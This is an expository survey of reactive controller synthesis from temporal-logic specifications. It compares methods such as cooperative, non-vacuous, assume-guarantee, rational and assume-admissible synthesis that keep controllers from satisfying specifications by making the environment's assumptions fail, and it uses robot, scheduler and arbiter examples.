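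Bloem and colleagues call a controller maximally cooperative if, after every history, its behavior from then on achieves a highest level still possible. To find such a controller, they have the tree automaton for each level track the current states of the automata for the four properties. If a transition leads to a state of a lower level's automaton, and a higher level is realizable from a state that records the same information, the construction redirects the transition to that state. The controller switches only to higher levels, so it switches finitely often.

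This also explains the decision to leave out demands about reachability at the start. The two stronger kinds of demand apply to every run, so they still hold when the environment's choices rule out some runs. A demand for a single good run fails if the environment departs from that run.

The same mechanism addresses laziness after an assumption fails. When one plane too many arrives at the flight control system described earlier, G may still be achievable. A controller that ensures G is on a higher level than one that only satisfies A → G, so a maximally cooperative controller keeps serving the planes if it can.

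For LTL specifications, the procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same bound as for ordinary LTL synthesis. The procedure has only 14 levels to consider, and combining the automata for the four properties enlarges them only polynomially. If the specification is given as deterministic automata of the kind the procedure uses, the time is polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of pairs in the acceptance condition.

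Bloem and colleagues point out that, despite the equal worst-case bounds, synthesis can take longer in practice and produce a larger controller, because their automata are larger than those in standard synthesis. Their paper contains no experiments, and nobody appears to have published an implementation of the whole procedure since.

In *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗*, Khalimov and Bloem (2017) present what they describe as the first synthesis tool for CTL*, which can express non-conflictingness. When A and G depend only on what happens infinitely often, each level of the hierarchy can be written in CTL*, so such a tool could in principle synthesize a controller for any single level. It would not by itself provide the switch to a higher level during operation.

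### One level for robot missions

The general procedure takes too much computation for robotics, so Ehlers and colleagues developed a faster version for GR(1). It enforces only one level of cooperation, the technician's in the repair contract, where A → G holds on every run and it always remains possible to satisfy A. In the patrol example, the robot may corner the obstacle for a while but must eventually let it out.

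Their algorithm first deletes every move of the controller that would leave the environment without a legal move. This removes the kind of blocking that the jtlv tool produced. It then computes the winning states with the standard formula and two additional conditions:

- From every waiting state, some path must lead to the controller's current goal or to a state closer to it, without leaving the waiting states first.
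- From every winning state, and for each liveness assumption, some path through winning states must lead to a point where the environment satisfies that assumption.

The first condition excludes states in which the controller can wait only by obstructing the environment. The second covers assumptions that the controller doesn't need for its own task and could otherwise violate without loss, as when the coach injures a player and still wins. Majumdar and colleagues add these assumptions to the guarantees.

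A GR(1) controller pursues its goals in a fixed cycle, and the cooperative controller adds the environment's goals to that cycle. When an environment goal comes up, the controller prefers moves that bring the run closer to that goal. If the environment's choices prevent further progress, the controller skips to the next goal, since the environment had the opportunity to reach this one.

Ehlers and colleagues implemented the method as a plug-in for slugs and timed it on a laptop with 4 GB of memory. The smaller test was the patrol on the 15-by-8 grid. The larger was a delivery scenario in a randomly generated 32-by-32 maze with a moving obstacle and a door that the specification assumes is open infinitely often. The robot's position, the obstacle's position and the door's state together give 2²¹, or about two million, game positions. The times below include checking that a controller exists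 and computing one.

| Scenario | Standard synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 8 patrol | 0.8 s, 83.0 MB | 1.3 s, 83.9 MB |
| 32 × 32 delivery | 27.7 s, 204.9 MB | 464.1 s, 590.3 MB |

Cooperation made little difference to the computation for the patrol scenario, but the delivery scenario took almost 17 times as long and nearly three times as much memory. The solver went through the innermost computation 23,276 times. Mazes are hard for any GR(1) solver because the intermediate results contain the shortest paths between all pairs of cells. Eight minutes is acceptable for a computation that engineers run once, before the robot starts. But two scenarios on simple grids don't show much about how the method scales to other specifications. Ehlers and colleagues expect it to do better on coarser maps, but they haven't tested this.

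The method can fail if the environment is able to trap itself in a state where it has no legal move, because no controller can then keep A reachable. For such cases, Ehlers and colleagues suggest computing both a cooperative and a standard controller. The robot follows the standard one until it reaches a position from which the cooperative one works, then switches. The experiments did not include this two-level version of the general procedure's upward switch. Ehlers and colleagues add that few reasonable specifications have this problem, and that it probably indicates a mistake in the specification.

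Ehlers and colleagues also argue that editing the specification is a poor substitute for cooperative synthesis. An engineer could add an exception for the robot that waits just inside a door, but would also have to find all the other opportunities for obstruction, which can be numerous. Their appendix gives an example in which adding guarantees doesn't work. The controller has a counter that ranges from 0 to 3, and it can change the counter by at most one in each step. The counter starts at 2 and must reach 0 infinitely often, on the assumption that it reaches 3 infinitely often. The controller can make this assumption fail by leaving the counter at 2 forever. If the engineer forbids it to stay at 2, it can alternate between 1 and 2. Forbidding the step from 1 to 2 would prevent the counter from returning to 3 after reaching 0, and forbidding the step from 2 to 1 would prevent it from reaching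 0.

The example shows the limits of adding rules for the controller's steps, but it is less persuasive against repairing the assumptions. The controller alone sets the counter, so the environment plays no part. The assumption is therefore of the same kind as "eventually *out*", and an engineer could delete it. The controller would then have to reach 0 infinitely often. If the designer wants the counter to visit both 0 and 3, that requirement belongs in the guarantees.

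### Controllers that ignore part of their specification

The hierarchy compares controllers only by whether A and G hold or remain reachable. In behaviour 5 of the repair contract, the provider sends the customer a new computer in every step, even when the old one works. A provider who sends one only after a breakdown is on the same level. A controller that grants in every round is also on the same level as one that answers each request individually.

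In related work, Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (*Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems*, 2017) distinguish such controllers using vacuity, a concept engineers use when they check finished designs against specifications. They say a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it. The test replaces one occurrence of a signal with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In always (r → eventually g), where r is a request and g is a grant, replacing r with "true" gives "infinitely often g". A controller that grants in every round satisfies this stronger formula too, so its success does not depend on the requests.

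A non-vacuous controller must allow at least one run on which the stronger formula fails. Here, that is a run on which grants stop at some point, presumably because there are no more requests. Such a run is called an interesting witness. For a formula φ, the full requirement is that φ holds on every run and that each possible replacement has an interesting witness.

This notion is broader than vacuous satisfaction of A → G as defined at the beginning, but the two overlap. If a controller makes A false on every run, A → G stays true whatever replaces the signals in G, so the controller also fails the new test. An interesting witness for a signal that occurs only in G must be a run on which A holds, and G also holds on that run because the controller satisfies A → G.

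One such run is enough, however, so a controller could allow a single run on which A and G both hold and force the environment to violate A as soon as it deviates from that run. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer excluded reachability at the start from their hierarchy because of this weakness. Non-vacuous synthesis, which wasn't designed to rule out assumption-violating controllers, therefore rules out only the crudest of them.

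The longer account by Bloem, Chockler and colleagues, *Vacuity in synthesis* (2021), treats non-vacuity as a matter of degree. One controller is less vacuous than another if it has an interesting witness for every input sequence for which the other has one, and for at least one more. Their tool, which extends the synthesizer PARTY, can produce a sequence of controllers, each less vacuous than the last, and the user decides when to stop. For the two-client arbiter described at the beginning, the smallest controller simply alternates between the clients. In the next controller the tool generates, each client's requests affect what the controller does.

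Such a sequence does not always end in a best controller. For some specifications it goes on forever, with larger and larger controllers. For others, two controllers are incomparable because each has witnesses that the other lacks.

Bloem and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether less vacuous controllers are closer to what users want, especially since nobody in industry specifies real systems for synthesis. They ran a similar test instead, removing some of the requirements from three published arbiter specifications and running the tool on the rest. Each time, the tool produced a controller that satisfied the full original specification, after one, three and four rounds of improvement. They stress that this is not guaranteed in general. The three small arbiters also suit the method well, because the removed requirements mostly ruled out unnecessary grants, which the method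 already discourages.

### Levels that cannot be ranked

The levels of the cooperation hierarchy are only partially ordered. In the repair contract, behaviour 3 leaves the assumptions reachable but cannot ensure a working or replaced computer, while behaviour 4 ensures the guarantee but blocks the road for everyone, so neither level includes the other. The coach faces the same choice if injuring a player would make the win certain and playing fair would not. A procedure that returns the highest available level cannot choose between such levels, so the designer has to.

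Bloem and colleagues accept this, but reply that the right choice may depend on the application and that the designer can rank the levels by preference before synthesis, so that no choice is left open during operation. They also observe that this is the only incomparable pair among the six levels that ensure A → G. In their appendix they call the choice a matter of selfishness. Dividing the levels more finely, for instance by counting individual assumptions and guarantees, would have created more pairs for the designer to rank.

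The reply narrows the designer's choice but does not make it easier. The designer still has to choose between ensuring G at the environment's expense and relying on the environment to keep its assumptions, which is often exactly what is in dispute when a controller obstructs its environment.

In some other incomparable pairs, only one level ensures A → G. Bloem and colleagues recommend that level unless there are good reasons against it. This default can bring back the original problem. Suppose a controller can lock a door. A requires that the door opens infinitely often, and G requires that it opens infinitely often to a visitor. The controller cannot make visitors come, so it can ensure A → G only by locking the door for good if it keeps opening and nobody comes in. A controller that never locks the door always leaves A and G reachable together but does not ensure A → G, so the default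 favours the controller that can lock it for good. The non-conflicting requirement would reject both controllers, and the engineer would learn that the specification has no acceptable solution.

The hierarchy also treats the two sides differently, since it includes the demand A → G but not the converse, G → A, which would require the controller to ensure the environment's assumptions whenever it achieved its own guarantees. Bloem and colleagues concede that leaving this out goes somewhat against the idea of cooperation. They justify it by saying that their task is to build one correct controller that helps its environment where this is reasonable, without supposing that the environment has goals of its own or pursues them rationally.

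## The view that the environment has goals of its own

In the standard synthesis game, the environment's only aim is to make the controller fail. Some researchers regard this as the real mistake. In their view, the obstacle in the maze is another robot with its own places to visit, and a client sends requests to get grants. These components aren't trying to defeat the controller, but they won't do whatever it needs either. The assumptions A are then the other component's goal, just as the guarantees G are the controller's.

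The game is then no longer zero-sum, because both sides can win and both can lose. A controller that makes A false harms a component that was trying to achieve A, and that component may change its behaviour in response. The proposals differ mainly in how they expect the component to behave.

### Two programs that must both succeed

Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (2007), apply this idea to the design of two programs that run side by side. They call the programs "conditionally competitive", meaning that each puts its own specification first and obstructs the other only if this doesn't endanger its own success. Let φ1 and φ2 be the specifications of programs P1 and P2. Assume-guarantee synthesis looks for a pair of programs that meets three conditions:

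- When P1 runs with any program in place of P2, every run satisfies φ2 → φ1.
- When P2 runs with any program in place of P1, every run satisfies φ1 → φ2.
- When P1 and P2 run together, every run satisfies both φ1 and φ2.

If P1 is the controller and P2 its environment, the condition on P1 is the familiar A → G. The condition on P2 is the converse, G → A, which the cooperation hierarchy leaves out. An engineer can later replace either program with any other that meets the same specification, and the remaining program will still meet its own.

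Bloem and colleagues illustrate the rule with two processes, P1 with output o1 and P2 with output o2, each of which can read the other's output. φ1 requires P1 to switch o1 on infinitely often, but never in two consecutive rounds. φ2 requires P2 to copy o1 with a delay of one round. If P1 switches o1 on in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, a P2 that ignores o1 and switches o2 on in rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on satisfies φ2. But the same P2 fails with a P1 that switches o1 on every second round, which φ1 also allows. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore rules out the fixed schedule and allows a P2 that reads o1 and copies it.

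In a variant of the example, φ2 also forbids o2 from being off for two rounds in a row. The two processes can still succeed together if P1 signals every second round and P2 copies it. But no P2 satisfies φ1 → φ2, because a P1 that signals every third round meets φ1 and makes φ2 impossible to satisfy, so the variant has no solution under assume-guarantee synthesis. φ1 is too weak for P2's task. If φ1 also forbade o1 from being off for two rounds in a row, P2 could switch o2 on in the first round and copy o1 from then on.

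Chatterjee and Henzinger's example is mutual exclusion, a standard problem in concurrent programming. Two processes share a critical section, a stretch of code that only one of them may execute at a time. A process that wants to enter raises a flag, sets a shared variable called *turn* to the other process's number, and waits while some condition holds. After leaving, it lowers its flag and either asks again or stays idle, possibly forever. Each process's specification requires that the two are never in the critical section together, and that the process eventually enters whenever it has raised its flag. The task is to choose the waiting condition from eight candidates.

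If the processes only have to succeed together, each can wait while *turn* is set to the other. They then enter the critical section alternately, which works as long as both keep requesting entry, but if one stops, the other waits forever. If each process instead has to succeed against every possible partner, there is no solution, because the partner could enter at any time.

Assume-guarantee synthesis selects a condition between these extremes, under which a process waits only while the other's flag is up and *turn* is set to the other. This gives Peterson's protocol, a classic solution to the problem. A process can then keep the other from meeting its specification only by violating its own, for instance by raising its flag and never entering. Chatterjee and Henzinger show this by working through the candidates case by case, and they report no experiments.

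### Why the two implications are not enough

The requirement that both specifications hold when the programs run together is not redundant in general. Bloem and colleagues remark that if each process satisfies its implication in an arbitrary environment, the two processes together satisfy φ1 and φ2, but this does not always follow.

Suppose φ1 is "eventually o1" and φ2 is "eventually o2". Process P1 switches on o1 once o2 is on, and not before, and process P2 does the same with the outputs reversed. P1 satisfies φ2 → φ1 against every environment, because if o2 comes on, o1 follows. P2 satisfies φ1 → φ2 for the same reason. But when the two run together, each waits for the other and neither output comes on, so both implications hold only because φ1 and φ2 are false.

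The same thing can happen in the maze. The robot's intended strategy begins by waiting for the obstacle to move up, and an obstacle could follow the mirror image of that strategy. Each strategy reaches its goals whenever the other side keeps reaching its own, but together they leave the robot and the obstacle in their corners forever, so one of the two needs a strategy that moves first.

The remark does hold for safety properties if the implication is read more strictly. Suppose each process keeps its safety property for at least one round longer than the other has kept its own. Then neither process can break its property first, and they can't both do so in the same round, so by induction both properties hold forever. The plain implication is too weak even for safety properties, because if φ1 and φ2 are the same formula, φ2 → φ1 is true whatever the programs do.

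Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) is a classic treatment of this kind of circular reasoning. The induction does not work for liveness properties, because they have no first round in which they fail. Chatterjee and Henzinger avoid the problem by requiring joint success as a separate condition. This also rules out a controller that never grants, since no client can achieve A alongside it.

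### Solutions that rely on threats

Joint success concerns only what the two chosen programs do together. If the environment behaves differently, the controller again has to satisfy only A → G, and it can do that by making A false.

Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, show how bad the result can be with the example of a device driver that requests two tasks from an operating system's scheduler. The driver and the scheduler take turns. The scheduler must never run both tasks at once. It must run task 1 on its first or second turn after a request, and task 2 on exactly its second turn. The driver must request each task infinitely often but must not repeat a request until the scheduler has granted it.

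Suppose the driver and the scheduler settle on a fixed routine. The driver requests task 1, and the scheduler runs it immediately. The driver then requests task 2, and the scheduler waits one turn before running it. Then the cycle repeats. If the driver departs from this routine, the scheduler never runs anything again. If the scheduler departs from it, the driver requests both tasks in every round, which makes the scheduler's specification impossible to meet.

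This pair meets all three conditions. Both specifications hold on the routine. If one side departs from it, the other makes the departing side's specification false, which makes its own implication true. But a driver that began by requesting task 2, as its specification allows, would never get any service. The scheduler violates the assumptions on every run but one. A non-conflicting scheduler could not do this, because it must leave the driver a way to comply after every history.

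The threats are part of the theory behind the method. Chatterjee and Henzinger compute their solutions with secure equilibria, which *Games with Secure Equilibria* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski, 2004) introduced. Each player wants above all to achieve its own goal and, other things being equal, wants the other to fail. A player's best outcome is therefore to win alone, followed by both winning, both losing, and only the other winning. An equilibrium in which both win is secure if a player who deviates to harm the other can be made to lose in retaliation.

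This protection depends on the environment being able to respond by making the controller's guarantee fail. In the request and grant specification, the client cannot do this to a controller that answers every request but withholds the later grant, because that controller's guarantee holds on every run. No client can therefore satisfy G → A, and assume-guarantee synthesis finds no solution, even though a controller that grants in the round after each request would serve the client well. Changing the guarantee so that only later grants count restores a solution.

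The original method also assumed that each process can read all of the other's variables. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues point out that this makes some synthesized programs cumbersome or impossible to build, because real processes have local variables that others cannot read. They extend assume-guarantee synthesis to processes with partial information, so that an engineer can modify one process without resynthesizing or reverifying the whole system.

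### Synthesis for rational agents

In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) treat the environment as a set of agents that act to achieve their own goals. Their opening example is a file-sharing network with two agents that each want to download infinitely often. Each can download only while the other uploads, and neither gains anything by uploading. In the standard game, neither agent can ensure its goal, because the other may never upload.

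Suppose Agent 0 announces that it will upload in the first round and afterwards copy what Agent 1 did in the previous round. To achieve its own goal of downloading infinitely often, Agent 1 must then also upload infinitely often, so Agent 0 achieves its goal too.

Rational synthesis generalizes this example. It takes an LTL formula for the system's goal and one for each agent's goal, and produces a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The run in which everyone follows these strategies must satisfy the system's goal, and the agents must have no incentive to depart from their suggested strategies once the system's strategy is fixed.

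Fisman and colleagues consider three standard ways to make the condition on incentives precise:

- **Dominant strategies:** each agent's strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do.
- **Nash equilibrium:** no agent can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.
- **Subgame-perfect equilibrium:** the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that they would never produce.

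A Nash equilibrium is stable only if each agent expects the others to follow it. Fisman and colleagues compare this to a published technical standard. A programmer who implements the standard expects to meet other programs that implement it too, and if the standard is an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating. Bloem and colleagues find this unsatisfactory for modular design, because the system has to communicate strategies to the other components, and nothing ensures that it will still work if one of them meets its specification in a different way.

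### An equilibrium that blocks

The controller can still block when the environment consists of rational agents. In the request and grant specification, suppose the controller never grants and the strategy suggested to the client is never to ask. G holds because there are no requests to answer, and A fails because requests do not recur. The client cannot do better by changing its strategy, because no client can achieve A with a controller that never grants. These two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium that satisfies the system's goal, so rational synthesis may return them.

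The pair also satisfies the stricter solution concepts. When an agent cannot achieve its goal from any point, all its strategies are equally good after every history, so each is dominant and subgame-perfect. A blocked client is in this position, so it has no reason to switch strategies.

Bloem and colleagues observe that a Nash equilibrium may satisfy φ1 and violate φ2, as long as no other P2 could satisfy φ2. The variant in which o2 must not stay off for two rounds is an example. A P1 that signals every third round meets its own specification and makes P2's impossible to meet. Rational synthesis can therefore return this P1, even though a P1 that signals every second round would let both specifications be met.

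In *Synthesis with Rational Environments* (2016), Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi study a stricter version in which the system cannot choose the agents' equilibrium, so its goal must hold in every equilibrium the agents might play in response. This excludes the controller that never grants, because a client that asks once and then stays silent is also in equilibrium with it, and that client's request gets no answer. The controller that withholds only the later grant is still allowed, even though A fails on every run, because its guarantee holds whatever the client does, and therefore in every equilibrium.

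An engineer could add A to the system's goal, so that the suggested run must satisfy both A and G. This excludes controllers that block from the start, but it still allows threats. Brenguier and colleagues note that the scheduler that stops working after any departure from the routine is a solution under both versions of rational synthesis and all three solution concepts.

### Admissible strategies

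Brenguier and colleagues object that these threats harm the player who carries them out. When the driver departs from the routine, the scheduler gives up, even though it could often still meet its own specification. They propose to rule out such behaviour using dominance, a concept from game theory.

One strategy dominates another if it achieves the player's goal in every case where the other does, and in at least one more. The cases are the possible strategies of the other players. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Assume-admissible synthesis looks for an admissible strategy for each player that achieves that player's goal against all admissible strategies of the others.

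The controller's goal here is G, not A → G, so making A false does not achieve it. Never granting is a dominated strategy, because granting in every round achieves G against every client. The scheduler's threat is also dominated, by a strategy that follows the same routine but keeps trying to run the tasks on time after a departure.

In the scheduler example, neither side can achieve its goal against every opponent. But a driver that repeats a request too early can no longer achieve its goal, so an admissible driver never does this while its goal is still possible. The scheduler can therefore run task 1 immediately and task 2 on its next turn if both requests have just arrived, and otherwise run whichever task is due. This strategy fails against a driver that requests both tasks in every round, but it succeeds against every admissible driver.

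Brenguier and colleagues prove that if every player has such a strategy, any combination of these strategies achieves all the goals. The players do not need to agree on a routine, and different teams can build their components separately. If some players switch to other admissible strategies, the remaining players still achieve their goals.

This result requires a solution for every player, not only the controller. A controller that answers every request but withholds the later grant achieves G against every client, so it is admissible and passes the controller's test. The client fails its test because no client strategy achieves A against this controller. Under assume-admissible synthesis, the specification therefore has no solution. But an engineer who checked only the controller's half of the problem could accept a blocking controller. If the guarantee counts only later grants, both halves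 have solutions.

### How the algorithm uses admissibility

The algorithm gives each state of the game graph a value for each player. The value is 1 if the player can force a win from that state, −1 if the player cannot win even with everyone's help, and 0 otherwise. A player following an admissible strategy never moves to a state where its own value is lower.

Brenguier and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state graph. Player 1 moves at s1 and wants the run to visit s2 infinitely often, while player 2 moves at s2 and wants it to visit s1 infinitely often. Either player can also move to s3, a dead end where both players lose, so neither can force a win. But an admissible player never moves to s3, so player 2 always returns to s1, and player 1 wins by always moving to s2.

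Preserving the value is not enough, because player 1 could do that by staying at s1 forever. A run that remains at value 0 must therefore either satisfy the player's goal or keep returning to help states, which are states where another player has at least two moves that leave the goal possible.

The controller's task is then an ordinary game with a new implication. The controller must play admissibly and achieve G on every run that admissible play by the environment could produce. It cannot satisfy this implication by forcing the environment to play inadmissibly, because the environment always has an admissible strategy in these games. The rule thus replaces A with an assumption that the environment can meet by itself, as the advocates of repair ask. Brenguier and colleagues also show that assume-admissible synthesis has a solution if the environment can guarantee A by itself and some controller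 satisfies A → G.

When each player's goal is to visit a given set of states infinitely often, deciding whether a solution exists is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time. If a goal can be any condition on which states recur infinitely often, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist. Both bounds depend on the size of the game graph, which can be far larger than the specification, so Brenguier and colleagues add a method for computing strategies on simplified graphs.

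*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) explains that admissibility corresponds roughly to the first step of a longer procedure. Once every player has discarded its dominated strategies, some of the others may be dominated in the game that remains, and the players can repeat the process until nothing changes. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends admissibility to games in which the players move at the same time.

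### What admissibility asks of the environment

Majumdar and colleagues consider assume-admissible synthesis close to their own approach. But they note that it assumes more than just that the environment achieves its liveness goals when the controller lets it, and requires solving two synthesis problems instead of one.

The difference is visible in the maze where the only assumption, A, is that the obstacle keeps returning to the lower left cell. An obstacle that moves to the upper row risks losing that cell. It gives up a certain win for a possible one, so its strategy is dominated. The robot may then stop patrolling, as under the strategy-set definition of Aminof and colleagues, even if the obstacle gets back safely and A holds. The robot's own strategy must still be admissible, and it is if the robot would resume patrolling once the obstacle has visited the upper right cell. Majumdar and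 colleagues would reject this robot because it violates A → G.

In other cases, admissibility is too weak a requirement. An example, constructed here from the definitions, is the original maze, where the obstacle has to visit both of its cells. For any given robot strategy, suppose the obstacle moves to the upper middle cell and waits there until the robot departs from that strategy. Some robot might depart from it and then let the obstacle reach both goals, but block any obstacle that moved on earlier. No other obstacle strategy therefore dominates waiting, which makes waiting admissible. But the actual robot never departs from its strategy, so the obstacle stays in the middle column forever and the robot cannot finish its patrol.

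Every robot strategy faces an admissible obstacle of this kind, so assume-admissible synthesis has no solution for the original maze. Non-conflicting synthesis has one, because the robot leaves the waiting obstacle free to reach its goals, and A → G does not require the robot to succeed on a run where the obstacle never reaches them. Assume-guarantee synthesis also has a solution if the obstacle goes first.

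The waiting obstacle is admissible but optimistic, since it passes up an open route to wait for help that may never come. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) finds that admissible strategies can also be "overly optimistic" in games where strategies have costs. In these games, even a winning strategy may be inadmissible, which cannot happen when the only outcomes are winning and losing. The paper therefore proposes synthesizing strategies that are both admissible and winning.

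All of these methods also require the engineer to know the environment's goals. For modules that one team designs together, the specifications provide them. A person who shares a corridor with a robot has no written specification, and a noisy sensor has no goal at all. Assume-admissible synthesis can represent such a component as a player whose goal is always satisfied. All its strategies are then admissible, so the controller has to succeed against all of them, as in the standard game.

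## Where the proposals disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what the assumptions A represent. They can limit what the controller is responsible for, describe another component, or state that component's goal. The same LTL formula can express all three, but the right response to a controller that makes A false depends on which one is meant.

### What an assumption is

Reading A → G as a limit on liability fits a contract. In Bloem and colleagues' computer-repair contract, the provider assumes that a technician who can reach the customer will eventually fix the computer. This assumption excludes faults in the customer's own software, for which the provider is not responsible. If such a fault keeps the computer broken, the provider has not breached the contract, and A → G is satisfied. But a limit on liability only determines who bears the loss when an assumption fails. It does not entitle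 the provider to cause the failure, for example by blocking the road. Even for a contract, the implication is therefore correct only when the controller did not cause the failure. It is fully adequate only when nobody needs A to hold, as when the environment is an attacker.

In a modular design, the assumption A summarizes what another module does. If that module exists, A describes its code, and the engineer can check the two modules together. If another team has yet to build it, A is a goal that the team may pursue with any strategy. Assume-guarantee synthesis suits this second case because it allows either side to replace its program.

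A wall or a sensor has no goals and cannot agree to a contract, so an assumption about a physical environment can only describe it, and the description may be wrong. Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions on physical components and human operators. Maoz and Ringert's Lego forklift shows why. An early assumption was that once the forklift turned, its distance sensor would read "clear" in the next step. In a corner of the room, the forklift turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped. A weaker assumption, that the sensor would eventually read "clear", was still too strong. The forklift turned once, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear. Maoz and Ringert found a realistic version too complicated to write in GR(1).

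Some descriptions overlook the controller's ability to influence its environment. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes a controller as interacting with an environment that it cannot influence. If that were always true, no controller could falsify an assumption. But the paper also compares the assumptions of communicating components to a communication protocol, and a component can make it impossible for its partner to follow a protocol.

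*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) gives an example from planning, where the assumption describes the effects of the agent's actions. If the agent performs actions with conflicting effects at once, such as opening and closing the same door, the assumption requires the next state to satisfy a contradiction. No environment can produce that state, so the assumption fails. The description is accurate only if the agent performs legal combinations of actions, so the specification must require the agent to do so.

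When a task ends at a point the agent chooses, the agent can also make the assumption fail by stopping too early for the environment to fulfil it, if the assumption has to hold by then. Camacho and colleagues therefore let the environment satisfy the assumption over the whole infinite run, while the agent must reach its goal in a finite part of it.

De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues write in *Two-Stage Technique for LTLf Synthesis Under LTL Assumptions* that a formula is a meaningful assumption only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does. But their synthesis method also accepts formulas that fail this test, so the engineer still has to check for them.

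### Whether an open route is enough

Non-conflicting synthesis requires that the environment always has some way left to satisfy A, but that way may exist only in the model. The forklift waiting in the corner meets the requirement because the model treats the distance sensor as an input that the environment may set to "clear" at any time, even though a real wall cannot move. The forklift was a real robot, while the obstacle that needed to recharge its battery was a hypothetical example of the same gap between model and reality.

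One defence of the requirement is that an environment with some randomness will eventually do anything that always remains possible. Suppose the controller has finitely many states, A requires only that the run visit certain sets of states infinitely often, and the environment chooses each legal input with at least some fixed positive probability in every round. Under a non-conflicting controller, every set that A requires always remains reachable. So for some number of rounds k and some probability p > 0, the run reaches any given one of these sets within k rounds with probability at least p, wherever it starts. The probability of missing that set for n·k rounds is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. A therefore holds with probability 1, and so does G.

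The wait for a grant can be extremely long. The controller described earlier grants only after the client has kept an unrelated signal on for a thousand rounds. If the client sets that signal by tossing a fair coin, the first streak of a thousand takes 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 2 rounds on average, or about 10³⁰¹. Neither non-conflictingness nor a guarantee that the grant eventually comes with probability 1 limits how long the client may wait.

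An engineer could instead use the probabilities directly. In a Markov decision process, the environment acts at random and the controller maximizes the probability of reaching its goal. Bloem and colleagues note that the best controller against a random environment may still lose to an adversarial one. More fundamentally, a blocking controller already achieves the goal A → G with probability 1. Probabilities therefore help only if the engineer also changes the goal, for instance to "A and G".

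The approaches based on rationality ask whether the environment has a reason to satisfy the assumptions when the controller leaves it a way to do so. If a client wants grants and knows the controller's rule, it will keep the signal on for a thousand rounds. But as Bloem and colleagues point out, these approaches assume that all the players are rational and know each other's goals. A client that does not know about the signal still waits. The equilibrium in which the controller never grants and the client never asks also shows that having a reason to satisfy the assumptions does not give the environment a way to do so.

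The two demands therefore complement each other, because the route must exist and the environment must be able to find it and have an incentive to take it. An engineer can check this for two finished modules by verifying them together, but for a person or a physical process it depends on facts that the specification does not contain.

### When no correct controller spares the assumptions

In the maze and on the patrol map, tools returned blocking controllers although better alternatives existed. In a small example constructed here for illustration, there is no better alternative to blocking. Two robots share a dock with room for one, and each has its own parking space next to it. In each round, the other robot moves first and the controlled robot second. A robot can stay where it is, move from the dock to its space, or move from its space to the dock if the dock is free. The controlled robot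 starts on the dock.

- Assumption: infinitely often, the other robot is on the dock.
- Guarantee: from some round on, the controlled robot stays on the dock for ever.

No run satisfies both A and G, so A → G is true exactly when A is false. If the controlled robot leaves the dock even once, the other robot can take the dock and stay there, which makes A true and G false. The only correct controller therefore keeps its robot at the dock. Unlike the robot in the maze, this robot does its job, but by blocking the other one.

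This controller satisfies the plain implication. It also meets D'Ippolito and colleagues' criterion for best-effort controllers, because no controller that achieves G could have kept A attainable. The cooperation hierarchy places it at the same level as the provider who delivers new computers but blocks the road. Non-conflicting synthesis and assume-guarantee synthesis find no solution. The advocates of repair reject the assumption, because the other robot cannot guarantee that it will ever reach the dock.

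Reporting the conflict leaves the designer without a controller, but it is the best response in a modular design. If A is part of the other robot's specification, no pair of robots can meet both specifications, and with a controller that blocks, nobody would discover the contradiction until the robots were tested together.

A designer might reasonably accept the block if the controlled robot has broken down and must stay parked. But then A serves no purpose. The robot can guarantee G by itself, so the only correct controller is the same without A. Deleting A also removes the false claim that the other robot will keep visiting the dock.

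The engineer can weaken the guarantee by requiring the controlled robot to be on the dock only infinitely often, so that the robots can take turns, but must also assume that the other robot is off the dock infinitely often. Without that assumption, the other robot could enter the dock and never leave, which satisfies A and violates the weaker guarantee, so the controlled robot must still stay put.

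Under the revised specification, the robots can take turns. The controlled robot leaves the dock, enters again whenever it finds the dock free, and leaves in the next round, so the other robot gets a chance to enter after every departure. But a controller that keeps the robot in the dock forever also satisfies the revised specification, so a standard tool may still return it. The engineer therefore has to change the guarantee, the assumption and the criterion for controllers.

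Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Li and co-workers for systems with a human operator, such as an autopilot or a driving assistant. The method starts from an unrealizable specification and computes a counter-strategy for the environment. During operation, the controller monitors whether the environment is following that counter-strategy. It calls the operator at least a given number of steps before a possible failure, but not when the environment behaves harmlessly.

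This method would never raise an alarm at the dock, because A → G is realizable. The engineer would have to monitor a stricter requirement, such as "A and G". That is impossible from the first round, so calling a human would amount to reporting the conflict to the designer. Human intervention is more useful when the conflict depends on what the environment does. Adapting the method to non-conflictingness would take extra work, since the environment need not have a single ordinary counter-strategy in such games.

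### Best-effort strategies

A controller may also reach a situation where it can succeed but cannot guarantee success. Faella proposed in 2009 that it should then follow an admissible strategy. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) extend this idea to problems with assumptions and call the result a best-effort strategy. D'Ippolito and colleagues use "best-effort" in a different sense, which concerns whether A stays attainable.

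Let E be an assumption that the environment can guarantee, and let φ be the controller's goal. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it against the environment strategies that guarantee E. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if some strategy achieves φ against all of those environment strategies, then every best-effort strategy does too.

An equivalent test applies to each history that can still occur when the environment guarantees E. From that point, a strategy may be certain to succeed, certain to fail, or dependent on what the environment does. A best-effort strategy must always achieve the best of these three that any strategy could achieve from there.

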